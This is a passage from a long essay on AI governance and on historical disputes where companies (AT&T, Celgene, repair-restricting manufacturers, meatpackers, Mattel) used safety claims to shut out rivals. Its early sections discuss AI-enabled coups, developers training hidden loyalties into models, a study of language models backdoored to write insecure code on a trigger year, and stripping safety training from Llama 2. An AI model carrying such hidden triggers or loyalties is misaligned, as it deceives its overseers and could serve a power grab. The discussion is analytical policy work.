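| 20 independent holders, 1% each, where the others stop half of the catastrophes | 9.5% |
| One holder, 1%, with a 10% chance of abusing its monopoly | 10.9% |
| One holder, 1%, with a 17.4% chance of abusing its monopoly | 18.2% |
| One holder, 1%, with a 30% chance of abusing its monopoly | 30.7% |

Under the first set of assumptions, a monopoly is safer if its chance of abuse is below about 17%. That threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions. If the 20 holders all use copies of the same system, they share the same flaws, so each additional holder adds less risk. If they race each other and neglect testing, each becomes more dangerous. If the other holders can stop nine catastrophes in ten, the combined chance of catastrophe falls to about 2%, and a monopolist would have to be less than 1%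 likely to abuse its position to be as safe.

Whether companies that hold a technology can check one another depends on the danger. If one company prepared to seize a government, its competitors might notice and have months to resist. They could do very little about a pathogen that had already been released. A monopoly may therefore make sense for the capability to make pathogens but be reckless for the capability to seize a government, even within the same technology.

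Nobody can measure a future monopolist's chance of abuse, and two sensible people could easily put it at 3% and 30%. The candidate for the monopoly will probably give the lower figure. The chance can also change when a trustworthy director retires and someone else takes over. The threshold rises to about 35% if abuse would be only half as bad as the catastrophe, but some people would consider permanent, worldwide abuse worse than the catastrophe.

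### Who commands an obedient AI?

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend, and the resulting techniques would work for any operator. Rulers have always relied on people who might refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers who won't fire on a crowd, clerks who leak a document, or engineers who resign. An AI workforce that reliably obeyed would end that dependence, so solving the technical problem could make it easier to seize power.

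Abandoning the research would be a poor answer to this, because an AI that nobody controls might take power for itself, and many actors would build such systems anyway. A developer can take a middle course and train a model to follow its operator in most things but refuse to help with fraud or a coup. Someone still has to write those limits, and someone has to be able to check that the model doesn't contain an exception for its maker.

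In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power using advanced AI. Company or government leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are personally loyal to them. A developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that others, including armed forces, then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, giving them the equivalent of a vast staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could match.

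The report then describes several routes to concentrated power. A faction could turn military robots against the government that bought them, or build its own weapons. An elected leader could gradually remove the checks on his office, using AI to do work that officials had refused to do. This last route requires no dramatic event and resembles the gradual declines in the data on states of emergency.

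No one has yet carried out a coup in this way, and the argument assumes AI that can replace skilled people on a large scale. The idea of a hidden loyalty has some experimental support. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. However, the behaviours they tested were much simpler than a lasting loyalty to a person.

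Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to assist a coup, to let outsiders audit those models for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several parties. Sharing capabilities is in tension with Bostrom's argument because it increases the number of holders, and so the risk of an accident, to reduce the chance that one holder dominates the rest.

### One project or several?

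Some proposals in this dispute would move the development of the most advanced AI into a single project. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would prohibit such work everywhere else.

A single project could end the race between companies, so nobody would have to skip a test for fear of losing the lead. It would also have only one site to guard against theft. The public would know whom to hold responsible, and a project with a hundred governments on its board might be more accountable than a company with a few large shareholders.

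In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson asked whether Western countries should merge their AI efforts into one project, and tentatively concluded that they should not. Merging would stop the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between states. One site would be easier to guard but would also attract the best spies. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because its leaders would have no domestic rival with comparable AI. A project under the US government would also combine the most capable AI with the most powerful armed forces.

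Much depends on how the project is set up. Peltz's findings about courts and opposition parties suggest looking for outside bodies with the power to inspect the project and the independence to obstruct it. Secrecy would make such oversight difficult, because a project that hides its work from spies will also hide most of it from legislators, and inspectors would need clearances that the project or its government could withdraw.

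### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, rejected proposals for governments to license the development of frontier models in a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that the law should govern harmful uses instead, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a paper maker can guarantee what people will write on the paper. In his view, licensing development would give a few companies and governments full access to the models and leave everyone else with limited access or none, an imbalance that would be worse the more powerful AI turned out to be. Howard also expected criminals and hostile states to steal the models eventually, and the public would then lack comparable tools to defend itself.

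Howard has spent years publishing free AI software and courses, so he has a stake in openness. He doesn't claim that openness is safe. He describes the balance between defending society and letting society defend itself as delicate, and argues about which way of getting it wrong is worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly however fast the technology improves. That leaves time to prepare for harm, and they recommend building resilience, society's ability to absorb and respond to harm that nobody foresaw. To counter fraud, they would strengthen the email filters and browsers that stop fraudulent messages rather than try to keep models away from fraudsters, because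 a model lacks the information to distinguish a polite letter meant for marketing from one meant for theft.

They call the opposite policy nonproliferation, meaning that only a few trusted parties keep the dangerous capability. Nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as the cost of training a given model falls. It also makes society brittle, because defences that rely on nobody else having the capability fail completely at the first leak. They object in particular to drastic measures that assume superintelligence is coming. They think such measures would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

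Supporters of restriction answer that publishing a model's weights can be a permanent mistake, because nobody can recall them if the developer learns a year later that the model can help design a pathogen. A developer who waits can still publish. Users can also remove the safeguards from a published model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, for less than $200.

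This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. Defenders can use the same AI to search for software flaws first, and they can write a patch within days, although users may take months to install it. A vaccine takes months at best, and people die in the meantime. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that a fair comparison should also consider what a release adds to existing tools. If a would-be poisoner could learn the same things in a library, withholding the model protects nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also weaker if AI advances or spreads faster than they expect, because resilience takes time to build.

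A mistaken restriction may also be permanent. A developer can lift a restriction it placed on itself, but if the restriction has given one company or government a decisive lead, that company or government may not let anyone lift it. How easily a restriction can be reversed therefore depends on who has the power to end it and whether they gain from keeping it.

Some restrictions are much narrower than a monopoly on the technology. Bostrom suggests that laboratories might order synthetic DNA from a small number of closely monitored suppliers instead of buying machines to make it themselves. Biologists could continue almost all their work, and a supplier could refuse an order for a dangerous virus. The suppliers would also gain a protected market, so a government adopting the idea would have to find out whether ten suppliers could operate as safely as three.

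## When companies kept rivals out on safety grounds, was the danger real?

Companies in several markets have claimed that only they, or people they chose, could do something safely, while would-be competitors disagreed. American courts and agencies examined the evidence in three such disputes, over telephones, medicines and repairs. The companies warned of dangers ranging from a muffled voice on the line to children born without arms, and each company could also obstruct the rivals it warned about.

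### Telephones

Before 1956 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran all long-distance service in the United States, and local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. Regulators accepted that monopoly as lawful. AT&T also had a monopoly on telephone sets and office switchboards. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Second Circuit, 1983), AT&T kept its equipment monopoly after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by cutting off customers who attached anyone else's devices.

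AT&T said the ban protected the network. Every telephone sends electrical signals into a shared system, so a faulty one might disturb other people's calls or injure a worker repairing the line. The ban was part of AT&T's tariffs, the charges and conditions that telephone companies file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It covered every device the telephone company had not supplied, so AT&T could forbid a product without testing it.

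The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. Its maker complained to the FCC about AT&T's ban on the device in December 1948, and the FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later, although it had found that the cup did no physical harm to the network. The only physical effect AT&T claimed was that the clumsy attachment would leave more receivers off the hook, which the FCC thought "largely conjectural". The remaining objection was that a speaker who pressed the cup to his face for privacy sounded quieter and somewhat distorted at the other end, and the FCC counted this as harm to the public.

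The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956) overturned that decision. A caller could get the same privacy, and at least as much distortion, by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. Either way, only the two people on the call noticed any difference. The judges held that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They added in a footnote, without deciding the point, that it seemed "inherently unfair" for AT&T to sell equipment until the FCC stopped it while a competitor had to wait for permission.

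The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its employees, its facilities or the service. AT&T rewrote the tariff but went on applying it to harmless products. One of these was the Carterfone, a cradle invented by a Texan named Thomas Carter. When an operator placed a telephone handset in the cradle, the person on the telephone could talk to someone on a two-way radio. The Carterfone had no direct electrical connection to the network. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, and he sued when AT&T threatened his customers.

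AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network without absolute control over every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Both worries were reasonable in general, but the hearing examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban because it had never distinguished harmful devices from harmless ones. The ruling left AT&T free to exclude equipment that actually caused harm and to propose reasonable technical standards.

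#### The connecting device

AT&T instead proposed a box to screen out harmful signals before they reached the network. From January 1969, customers could attach their own equipment if they also rented this "protective connecting arrangement", which AT&T supplied, installed and maintained. AT&T did not require one for its own equipment. Litton, which sold office switchboards, later produced evidence about two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. AT&T required a box at the hotel that bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer, but not at the one that leased its switchboard from AT&T.

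The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let the new terms take effect but expressly declined to approve them. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electricity company that insisted on making, installing and repairing every appliance its customers plugged in.

The economic historian Peter Temin gives a kinder account in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*. AT&T's new chairman, H.I. Romnes, was an engineer who publicly welcomed competition, and the box spared the company from inspecting its competitors' products. The engineers on its tariff committee were wary of outsiders and exaggerated minor hazards into potential disasters. They overlooked the experience of small independent telephone companies, military bases and television networks, which had all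 connected their own equipment for years without evident trouble. Temin thinks AT&T's worst mistake was to charge for the box. If it protected the network for everyone, all customers might reasonably have shared the cost.

The FCC also wanted a technical opinion from outside the dispute. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) supported AT&T's claim that the danger was real. Telephone workers handled live cables with bare hands, so a badly installed device could expose them to mains voltage. A signal that was too strong could leak into other people's calls, and people sending computer data had a reason to turn the power up because a stronger signal meant fewer errors. Faulty dialling could produce wrong numbers and wrong bills. The panel also found that AT&T's signal limits were technically valid.

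The panel did not agree that AT&T had to own the protection, and it considered two arrangements acceptable. One was AT&T's box, although the panel found some of the existing boxes complicated and only marginally effective. The other was a programme in which independent laboratories certified equipment against public standards and licensed technicians installed it. The panel rejected self-certification by manufacturers because marginal equipment would inevitably reach the market. It examined the engineering but not who should pay, so its approval of the box did not settle whether AT&T's terms were fair.

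Opinion inside AT&T was divided too. In early 1968 one of its task forces described a compulsory box as a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. A 1971 internal report said that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" from existing connections. In 1973 a new chairman, John deButts, nevertheless publicly opposed certification. Litton left the market within months and sued.

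A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 1983, but the judges had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton, and AT&T had a serious answer to part of the case. It blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal, and pointed out that several state regulators had also supported the box. According to History of Computer Communications, those regulators published a study in 1973 of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed the quality of service. But they had asked AT&T for the data, and AT&T wanted the Carterfone decision reversed.

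#### A public standard

In November 1975 the FCC found that customers had long used outside equipment with no demonstrated harm to the network. It replaced the compulsory box with a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rules. Manufacturers submitted each type of telephone to the FCC, which registered it if it met published technical limits. Customers could then plug in any telephone of that type. The programme reached office switchboards in stages, and by 1978 a properly registered and installed switchboard needed no extra protective circuitry.

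The limits covered each hazard the Academy had found. Part 68 defines harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, billing faults, and worse service for people who are not on the call. It excludes the quality of the user's own conversation, so a Hush-A-Phone that muffled its owner's voice would pass. AT&T could still object to a device as dangerous, but it had to show that the device broke a published limit. It also had to register its own new models under the same rules.

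The telephone companies and several states challenged the programme in the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) and lost. The majority thought they were trying to preserve "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. Judge Widener dissented over the price of home telephone service rather than safety. States used the profits on office equipment to keep home service cheap, and an association of state regulators estimated that competition would cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980. Widener did not vouch for the figure, but he thought the FCC should have studied it first. Cheap home service was a legitimate aim, which a state could have paid for openly by raising another charge, but it was not evidence that competitors' telephones were dangerous.

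Part 68 became less strict as experience accumulated. Since 2001 an industry council has maintained the technical criteria, and manufacturers have been able to declare their own equipment compliant. The Academy's panel had ruled that out in 1970, when nobody had experience of connecting equipment on a large scale.

### Medicines

Thalidomide caused severe malformations in some 10,000 children in the late 1950s and early 1960s, after doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it as a sedative and for nausea in pregnancy. A single dose during pregnancy can cause them. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, tightly controlled who received it. Celgene's lenalidomide, a chemical relative sold as Revlimid, followed in 2005 and became a major treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

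In 2007 Congress gave such controls a common legal basis, called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies. For the most dangerous drugs, the FDA may require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, and patients to enrol and take regular pregnancy tests. Ordinary wholesalers do not stock drugs covered by the tightest programmes. Nobody in this dispute seriously argued that thalidomide should be on open sale.

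The controls gave the original manufacturer an unexpected advantage. A company that wants to sell a generic copy must test it against the original to show the FDA that it delivers the same amount of drug into the bloodstream at the same rate. The FDA estimated that these tests usually require 1,500 to 5,000 units of the original. For most drugs, the generic company buys them from a wholesaler, but if the original manufacturer controls every sale, it has to ask its future competitor for them.

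Several manufacturers refused to sell, saying that the safety programme allowed sales only to certified pharmacies and patients. Their stronger argument was that if a volunteer in a badly run study became pregnant, the public would blame the drug and perhaps its original maker, which might be sued over a trial it did not control.

The FDA could test that argument directly, because it could read the generic company's plan for the study. Researchers can recruit men, and women who cannot become pregnant, and account for every capsule. If the FDA found that a plan protected volunteers as well as the official programme did, it offered to tell the original manufacturer that selling the samples would not violate the programme. Some manufacturers still did not sell them. The 2007 law already forbade companies to use these safety requirements to block or delay a generic, but the FDA could not force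 anyone to provide samples.

Mylan, a generic drug maker, sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that Celgene had refused for years to sell it thalidomide and lenalidomide, even after the FDA had accepted the safety terms of Mylan's proposed thalidomide study. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a brief that took no side on the facts but urged the court not to dismiss such claims at the outset. It warned that a manufacturer that could withhold samples might keep generics out indefinitely. The court let the case proceed. The companies settled in 2019, so no jury decided why Celgene had refused.

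The best evidence that the problem extended beyond one company comes from the FDA, which in 2018 published a list of around 50 drugs whose samples generic companies had reported trouble obtaining. It had received more than 150 such inquiries. These were complaints, not findings of wrongdoing. The list included drugs with no official safety programme, whose manufacturers had chosen to restrict distribution. One was Daraprim, a treatment for a parasitic infection, whose price Martin Shkreli's company had raised from $13.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015. In 2022 a federal judge found that the company had illegally blocked generic competition, partly by keeping samples from its rivals. Companies could therefore withhold samples even when a drug was not dangerous, although real danger gave them a better excuse.

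Celgene had also patented its method of controlling distribution. A competitor might therefore have to copy a legally required safety system and then be sued for copying it. In 2016 the US patent office's appeal board found key claims in two of these patents obvious, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2019.

#### What the delay cost

Estimates of the cost differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Matrix Global Advisors, a consultancy, calculated in 2014 that the misuse of restricted distribution cost the United States $5.4 billion a year. The generic manufacturers' trade association paid for that study and stood to gain from a high estimate. The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress funds and which had no commercial stake, estimated in 2018 that a law to stop the practice would reduce the federal deficit by nearly $4 billion over ten years.

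Those figures are equivalent to $5.4 billion and about $0.4 billion a year. The consultancy counted savings to private insurers and patients as well as to the government, and it assumed that competitors would otherwise have been on the market. The Budget Office counted only the effect that one law would have on the federal budget. The practice seems to have been expensive, though probably less so than the generic industry claimed.

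Congress passed that law, the CREATES Act, in December 2019. A generic company can now sue if the original manufacturer does not supply enough samples on commercially reasonable terms within 31 days. If the drug is under one of the strict safety programmes, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation by showing that its study will protect people adequately. A court can order the sale, award legal fees, and impose a payment of up to the revenue the manufacturer earned from the drug while it withheld the samples. The Act also protects the original manufacturer from liability if the generic company fails to follow proper safeguards, which addresses the manufacturers' most reasonable objection. It gives the FDA more freedom to let a generic company run its own comparable safety programme instead of negotiating a shared one with the original manufacturer.

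The pregnancy tests and certified pharmacies remained, and generic manufacturers must apply them to their own patients.

Getting samples was only one of the obstacles for generic companies. Generic lenalidomide did not reach American pharmacies until March 2022, under patent settlements that limited how much the companies could sell until early 2026. In 2020 a congressional committee's staff reported that Celgene had raised Revlimid's price 22 times, from $215 a pill to $719. Celgene's patents probably explain more of that increase than its refusal to sell samples does, and the CREATES Act did not change those patents.

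### Repairs

A phone's lithium-ion battery can catch fire if someone punctures or crushes it. Manufacturers of phones, tractors, cars and medical equipment cite dangers like this as a reason to restrict repairs to their own networks. They also argue that a stranger with access to a device's software could disable its security or steal the owner's data.

A manufacturer can control repairs by selling parts, manuals and diagnostic software only to shops it authorises. It can also use "parts pairing", in which the device checks the serial number of a new screen or battery and disables some features until the manufacturer's software approves the part. The manufacturer competes with the independent shops whose access it controls, because it earns money from repairs and a customer who can't get a phone mended may buy a new one.

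In 2019 the FTC asked manufacturers, repairers and researchers for evidence and held a public workshop. *Nixing the Fix*, its May 2021 report to Congress, mainly concluded that there was "scant evidence" to support the manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs. The FTC accepted that batteries can burn, but it had received no data showing that independent shops caused more injuries than authorised ones or were more likely to misuse customers' data. It also observed that manufacturers could reduce the danger by sharing instructions and parts, since a repairer with the right manual is less likely to puncture a battery.

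This is weaker evidence than the FCC had about the Carterfone. The FTC relied largely on what people chose to send it, and a lack of data on injuries does not prove that repairs are safe. But the large manufacturers repair millions of devices and see many that other shops have already opened. If independent repairs were causing a serious number of fires, the manufacturers were best placed to show it and had a strong reason to try.

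Manufacturers' best evidence consists of individual incidents and undisputed dangers. In 2011 an iPhone began to smoke on an Australian passenger plane after the plane landed in Sydney. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a repairer outside Apple's network had misplaced a small screw, which punctured the battery. Manufacturers warn about this kind of accident, but a single case can't show how often it happens or whether authorised repairers do better.

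The worry about privacy has gained some support since the FTC reported. In 2022 researchers at the University of Guelph left laptops with 16 repair services for a simple job and secretly logged what the technicians did. Technicians at six looked through the customer's files, and two copied some. But authorised repairers have violated customers' privacy too. In 2016 technicians at a repair centre run by an Apple contractor posted a customer's private photographs online from her phone. In either situation, a repair mode that locks personal files would protect the customer better than a rule about who may open the device.

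Bad repairs are more dangerous for medical equipment, since a badly repaired ventilator could kill someone. The FDA reviewed medical device repair in 2018 at Congress' request. It found too little objective evidence to conclude that repairs by independent firms posed a widespread danger. Many of the reports blaming poor servicing involved firms that had altered a device instead of repairing it. The FDA also considered independent firms critical to the health system because hospitals need quick repairs.

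#### When a regulator agreed with the manufacturers

The security argument is strongest for cars. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2020 Massachusetts voters approved a law that required carmakers to give owners and independent garages open remote access to vehicle data. In June 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety and has no repair business, told manufacturers not to comply because it feared that hackers could use the same access to operate the steering and brakes of many vehicles at once.

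Two months later the agency accepted a compromise. Carmakers could provide the data over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, so that a mechanic would have to be near the car. This would give independent garages the data they needed without giving a hacker in another country a way in. The manufacturers were right that open remote access was dangerous, but that did not justify keeping the data to themselves.

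In other industries, state laws have begun to replace manufacturers' control over repairs. New York's law on electronic devices took effect at the end of 2023, and Minnesota's and California's followed in 2024. These laws require manufacturers to offer independent shops and owners the parts, tools and manuals that authorised repairers get. New York lets a manufacturer supply a complete assembly instead of a single component when fitting the component wrongly could injure someone. Oregon went further and restricted parts pairing on new devices from 2025. It is too early to know whether injuries will rise under these laws, and counting them by type of repairer would help.

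### The competitor as approving body

The danger was real for thalidomide but not for the Hush-A-Phone. The size of the danger is little help in judging whether a company abused a restriction. Celgene's drugs were far more dangerous than anything Thomas Carter sold, yet Celgene was accused of refusing to sell even to a buyer whose precautions the FDA had accepted.

In each dispute, a company could use a safety restriction to keep out its own competitors. AT&T could ban a device without testing it, a drug manufacturer could withhold the samples a generic company needed for its application, and a phone manufacturer could make a working battery look defective. These companies could benefit from delay alone, without winning an argument about safety, because a company with most of the market keeps earning while its rival waits. Hush-A-Phone waited nearly eight years for its ruling, and Litton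 had left the market before the FCC acted.

Companies that keep rivals out on safety grounds may sincerely believe in the danger. AT&T's engineers probably did fear for the network they had spent their careers building, and Temin's account gives no reason to doubt it. But sincere people still tend to overestimate a danger when caution does them no harm and shuts out a competitor. AT&T would have needed unusual detachment to judge a rival's switchboard fairly.

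The better remedies stopped the company from deciding whether to admit its rivals but still used its technical knowledge. The Academy's panel relied on AT&T's understanding of its network and confirmed the company's signal limits. Celgene knew more than anyone about distributing thalidomide safely, and generic manufacturers now have to meet a comparable standard. In both cases the new rule also stated what a newcomer had to prove, and to whom. Most repair laws are less complete because they open up access without setting a standard of competence for repairers.

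A public agency is not automatically a fair judge, either. The FCC sided with AT&T for years in a dispute over a plastic cup, and state regulators defended the connecting box partly because AT&T's profits kept home telephone bills low. The FCC changed its policy only after a court ruling, a review by an outside panel of engineers and a persistent challenge from a Texan. These disputes are famous because someone challenged the restriction and largely won, so they don't show how often companies restrict their rivals for good reasons. A sensible restriction that nobody disputes leaves few court records.

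## When large companies backed safety laws, who gained?

AT&T could write its own ban on competitors' telephones, but most companies need a legislature to act for them. Large firms supported American laws on meat inspection, toy testing and tobacco. DuPont, the biggest maker of ozone-destroying gases, came to support the treaty that limited them. Each company had something to gain, but the public gained much more from some of these measures than from others.

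### Meat inspection

In the 1880s a few Chicago companies, led by Armour, Swift and Morris, slaughtered animals on a huge scale and shipped the meat east in refrigerated railway cars. Critics called them the Beef Trust, but they produced as much pork as beef. Some of the pork contained trichinae, parasitic worms that can sicken or kill people who eat the meat undercooked. Between 1879 and 1881 Germany and other European countries banned American pork. The bans also suited European farmers who had been asking for tariffs. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882.

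These figures come from *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024), a detailed account of the packers' lobbying. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, and regards the inspection laws as favours to big business. By his account, the packers hesitated to ask for inspection because it might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they saw that a government stamp could help them reopen foreign markets and answer their critics at home.

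The large meatpackers still fought over the details. An 1890 bill would have sent inspectors to the ports and required salted meat to spend 60 days in salt. Armour's lobbyist persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago and to apply the rules on salted meat only to exports to countries that demanded them. Germany kept its ban on American pork because nobody was inspecting carcasses, so in 1891 Congress required inspectors to examine animals for export before and after slaughter. Inspection was optional for companies that sold meat across state lines.

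Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and the Department of Agriculture sent most of them to the largest plants. The inspection stamp let the Chicago packers charge slightly more than small firms that had no inspector. Most of the foreign bans ended, and exports reached $114 million in 1900. But the packers lost money when an inspector condemned a carcass, a loss that uninspected firms avoided. The packers secretly sold some of the condemned meat until Congress set penalties for doing so in 1895, so the inspectors were evidently strict enough to cost them money.

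#### Whose health scare was it?

Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, argued that the 1891 meat inspection law and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 both partly reflected economic fears. Cheap refrigerated beef was driving local slaughterhouses out of business, and farmers feared the power of the few large companies that bought their animals. His argument challenged the traditional account that Congress acted to protect the public. In a passage quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, he reported finding no evidence of a major health problem from eating beef at the time.

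In this version, the packers' small competitors were among those with a commercial reason to raise the alarm. Local butchers accused the Chicago packers of selling diseased meat, and in 1889 they lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that animals be inspected live within the state, which would have shut out meat slaughtered in Chicago. Small firms can therefore use a safety claim against a large one. However, Libecap's finding is about beef, while the European bans were on pork. Newman concedes that the packers sold infected pork, though he adds that thorough cooking made it safe.

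#### The fight over who would pay

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described poisoned rats on the meat and workers falling into cooking vats. Meat sales fell. Investigators disagreed about how much of the novel was true. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Animal Industry accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation, but its own inspectors worked in the meatpacking plants, so it had a reason to defend them. President Theodore Roosevelt separately sent two other officials, who reported rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. Neither had experience in the industry, and Newman thinks they wrote what Roosevelt wanted to read.

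Senator Albert Beveridge then proposed a law that would have charged the packers for inspection. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers at the House hearings, said they would accept any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also asked Congress to extend inspection to the smaller firms, which had a "tremendous advantage" because they lost nothing to condemnations. Congress agreed to both requests. The 1906 Meat Inspection Act made inspection compulsory for meat sold across state lines, set sanitary standards for the plants, and charged the cost of inspection to taxpayers.

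What Wilson wanted had a good safety argument behind it. A compulsory rule protects more people than a voluntary one, and an inspector on a public salary has less reason to please the packer. But the department had a limited budget, and if it thought a firm too small to justify an inspector, it made the firm stop selling to other states. A small firm that did get an inspector might have to rebuild its plant, while the large packers' newer buildings needed few changes.

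According to Newman, the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. This figure, which comes from the trade press, doesn't measure closures, since a packer could give up interstate trade and still sell within its own state. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, but the First World War had brought them enormous export orders. By 1929 their share had fallen to 58%, as refrigerated trucks and grocery chains helped smaller packers compete. The law was still in force, so it had not given the large packers a lasting hold on the market.

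The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers welcomed regulation because it mainly burdened their small competitors. Newman corrects him on an important point, noting that the packers' opponents proposed the 1906 law and that the packers then lobbied to rewrite it in their favour. But Newman treats almost everyone involved as a special interest, including veterinarians who wanted jobs and a novelist who wanted fame, and by that standard no safety law could have honest supporters. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode defended a public-interest reading in *Arresting Contagion* (2015), arguing that animal diseases crossed state lines and no single farmer or state could control them.

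The effect on health is hard to establish because nobody kept reliable national figures on illness from meat. Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat and that a later federal campaign reduced tuberculosis in cattle, but he thinks refrigeration and other new technology would have reduced the danger anyway. Inspection did little about parasites called trichinae. The department began phasing out its microscopic checks for them in 1902, and autopsies around 1940 found them in about one American in six.

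### Toys

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled children's products from American shops, many because of paint containing lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage in children. Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price accounted for six recalls covering more than two million toys, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*. In August 2008 Congress almost unanimously passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The act also required makers of products for children aged 12 and under to have an independent laboratory test them.

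An exception in the law let a company use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found that this would protect consumers at least as well. The laboratory needed a "firewall" of procedures to protect its results from pressure by the manufacturer and to let staff report such pressure to the CPSC in confidence. Claims Journal (2009) reported that Mattel had pushed hard for the exception while Congress was considering the law.

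In 2009 the CPSC accredited seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify, in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California. A staff memorandum in Ewell (2009), *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*, describes how the agency chose them. Four senior officials separately read the training materials, manuals, attendance records and organisational charts, then met to compare views. They voted unanimously to accredit all seven, but refused two of the tests Mattel had applied to perform because the paperwork did not properly cite the federal standard.

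The officials judged whether Mattel had the right procedures, which is easier than judging whether an employee would report a failed test just before Christmas. International accreditors had also assessed the laboratories' technical competence and would examine them again at least every two years. Mattel argued that it could test more than any other toy company because its own experts worked a few feet from the production line. But Mattel's laboratories were already operating when the toys with lead paint reached the shops. The company had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, according to California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*.

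Independent laboratories have conflicts of interest too, because the manufacturer chooses and pays them. But an outside laboratory can survive losing one client, so it depends less on any one manufacturer than an in-house laboratory's employees do.

#### The cost to small makers

A test could cost from several hundred dollars to many thousands. A $1,000 test adds $2 to the cost of each toy in a run of 500, but only a fifth of a cent in a run of 500,000. A small workshop could not avoid the expense by building its own accredited laboratory. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, complained that a company at the centre of the problem now had an advantage over firms that had to pay outsiders for testing.

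The exception was also open to others. In 2010 the CPSC accredited two more of Mattel's laboratories, along with those of an American packaging company and a Chinese printer. *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests* (Kerr, Associated Press, 2010) reported that officials again found Mattel's testing would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory's. Mattel's advantage came more from its size than from a rule written for it alone, though it had helped to secure a rule that favored large companies.

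Makers of handmade toys and sellers of children's books campaigned for relief, and in August 2011 Congress amended the law, again almost unanimously. A company that sold no more than $1 million of consumer products a year could register as a "small batch" manufacturer and skip some outside tests for any product it made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. Its products still had to meet the same limits and undergo outside tests for the most serious dangers, including lead paint and small parts on which a child could choke. Congress also exempted ordinary books from outside testing.

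The amendment did not end outside testing. Two months later the CPSC approved the general rules for it, and Adler (2011) welcomed this in *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* as a significant step towards what Congress had intended. By then small makers had carried part of the burden for three years, although the CPSC had postponed some testing requirements after they protested.

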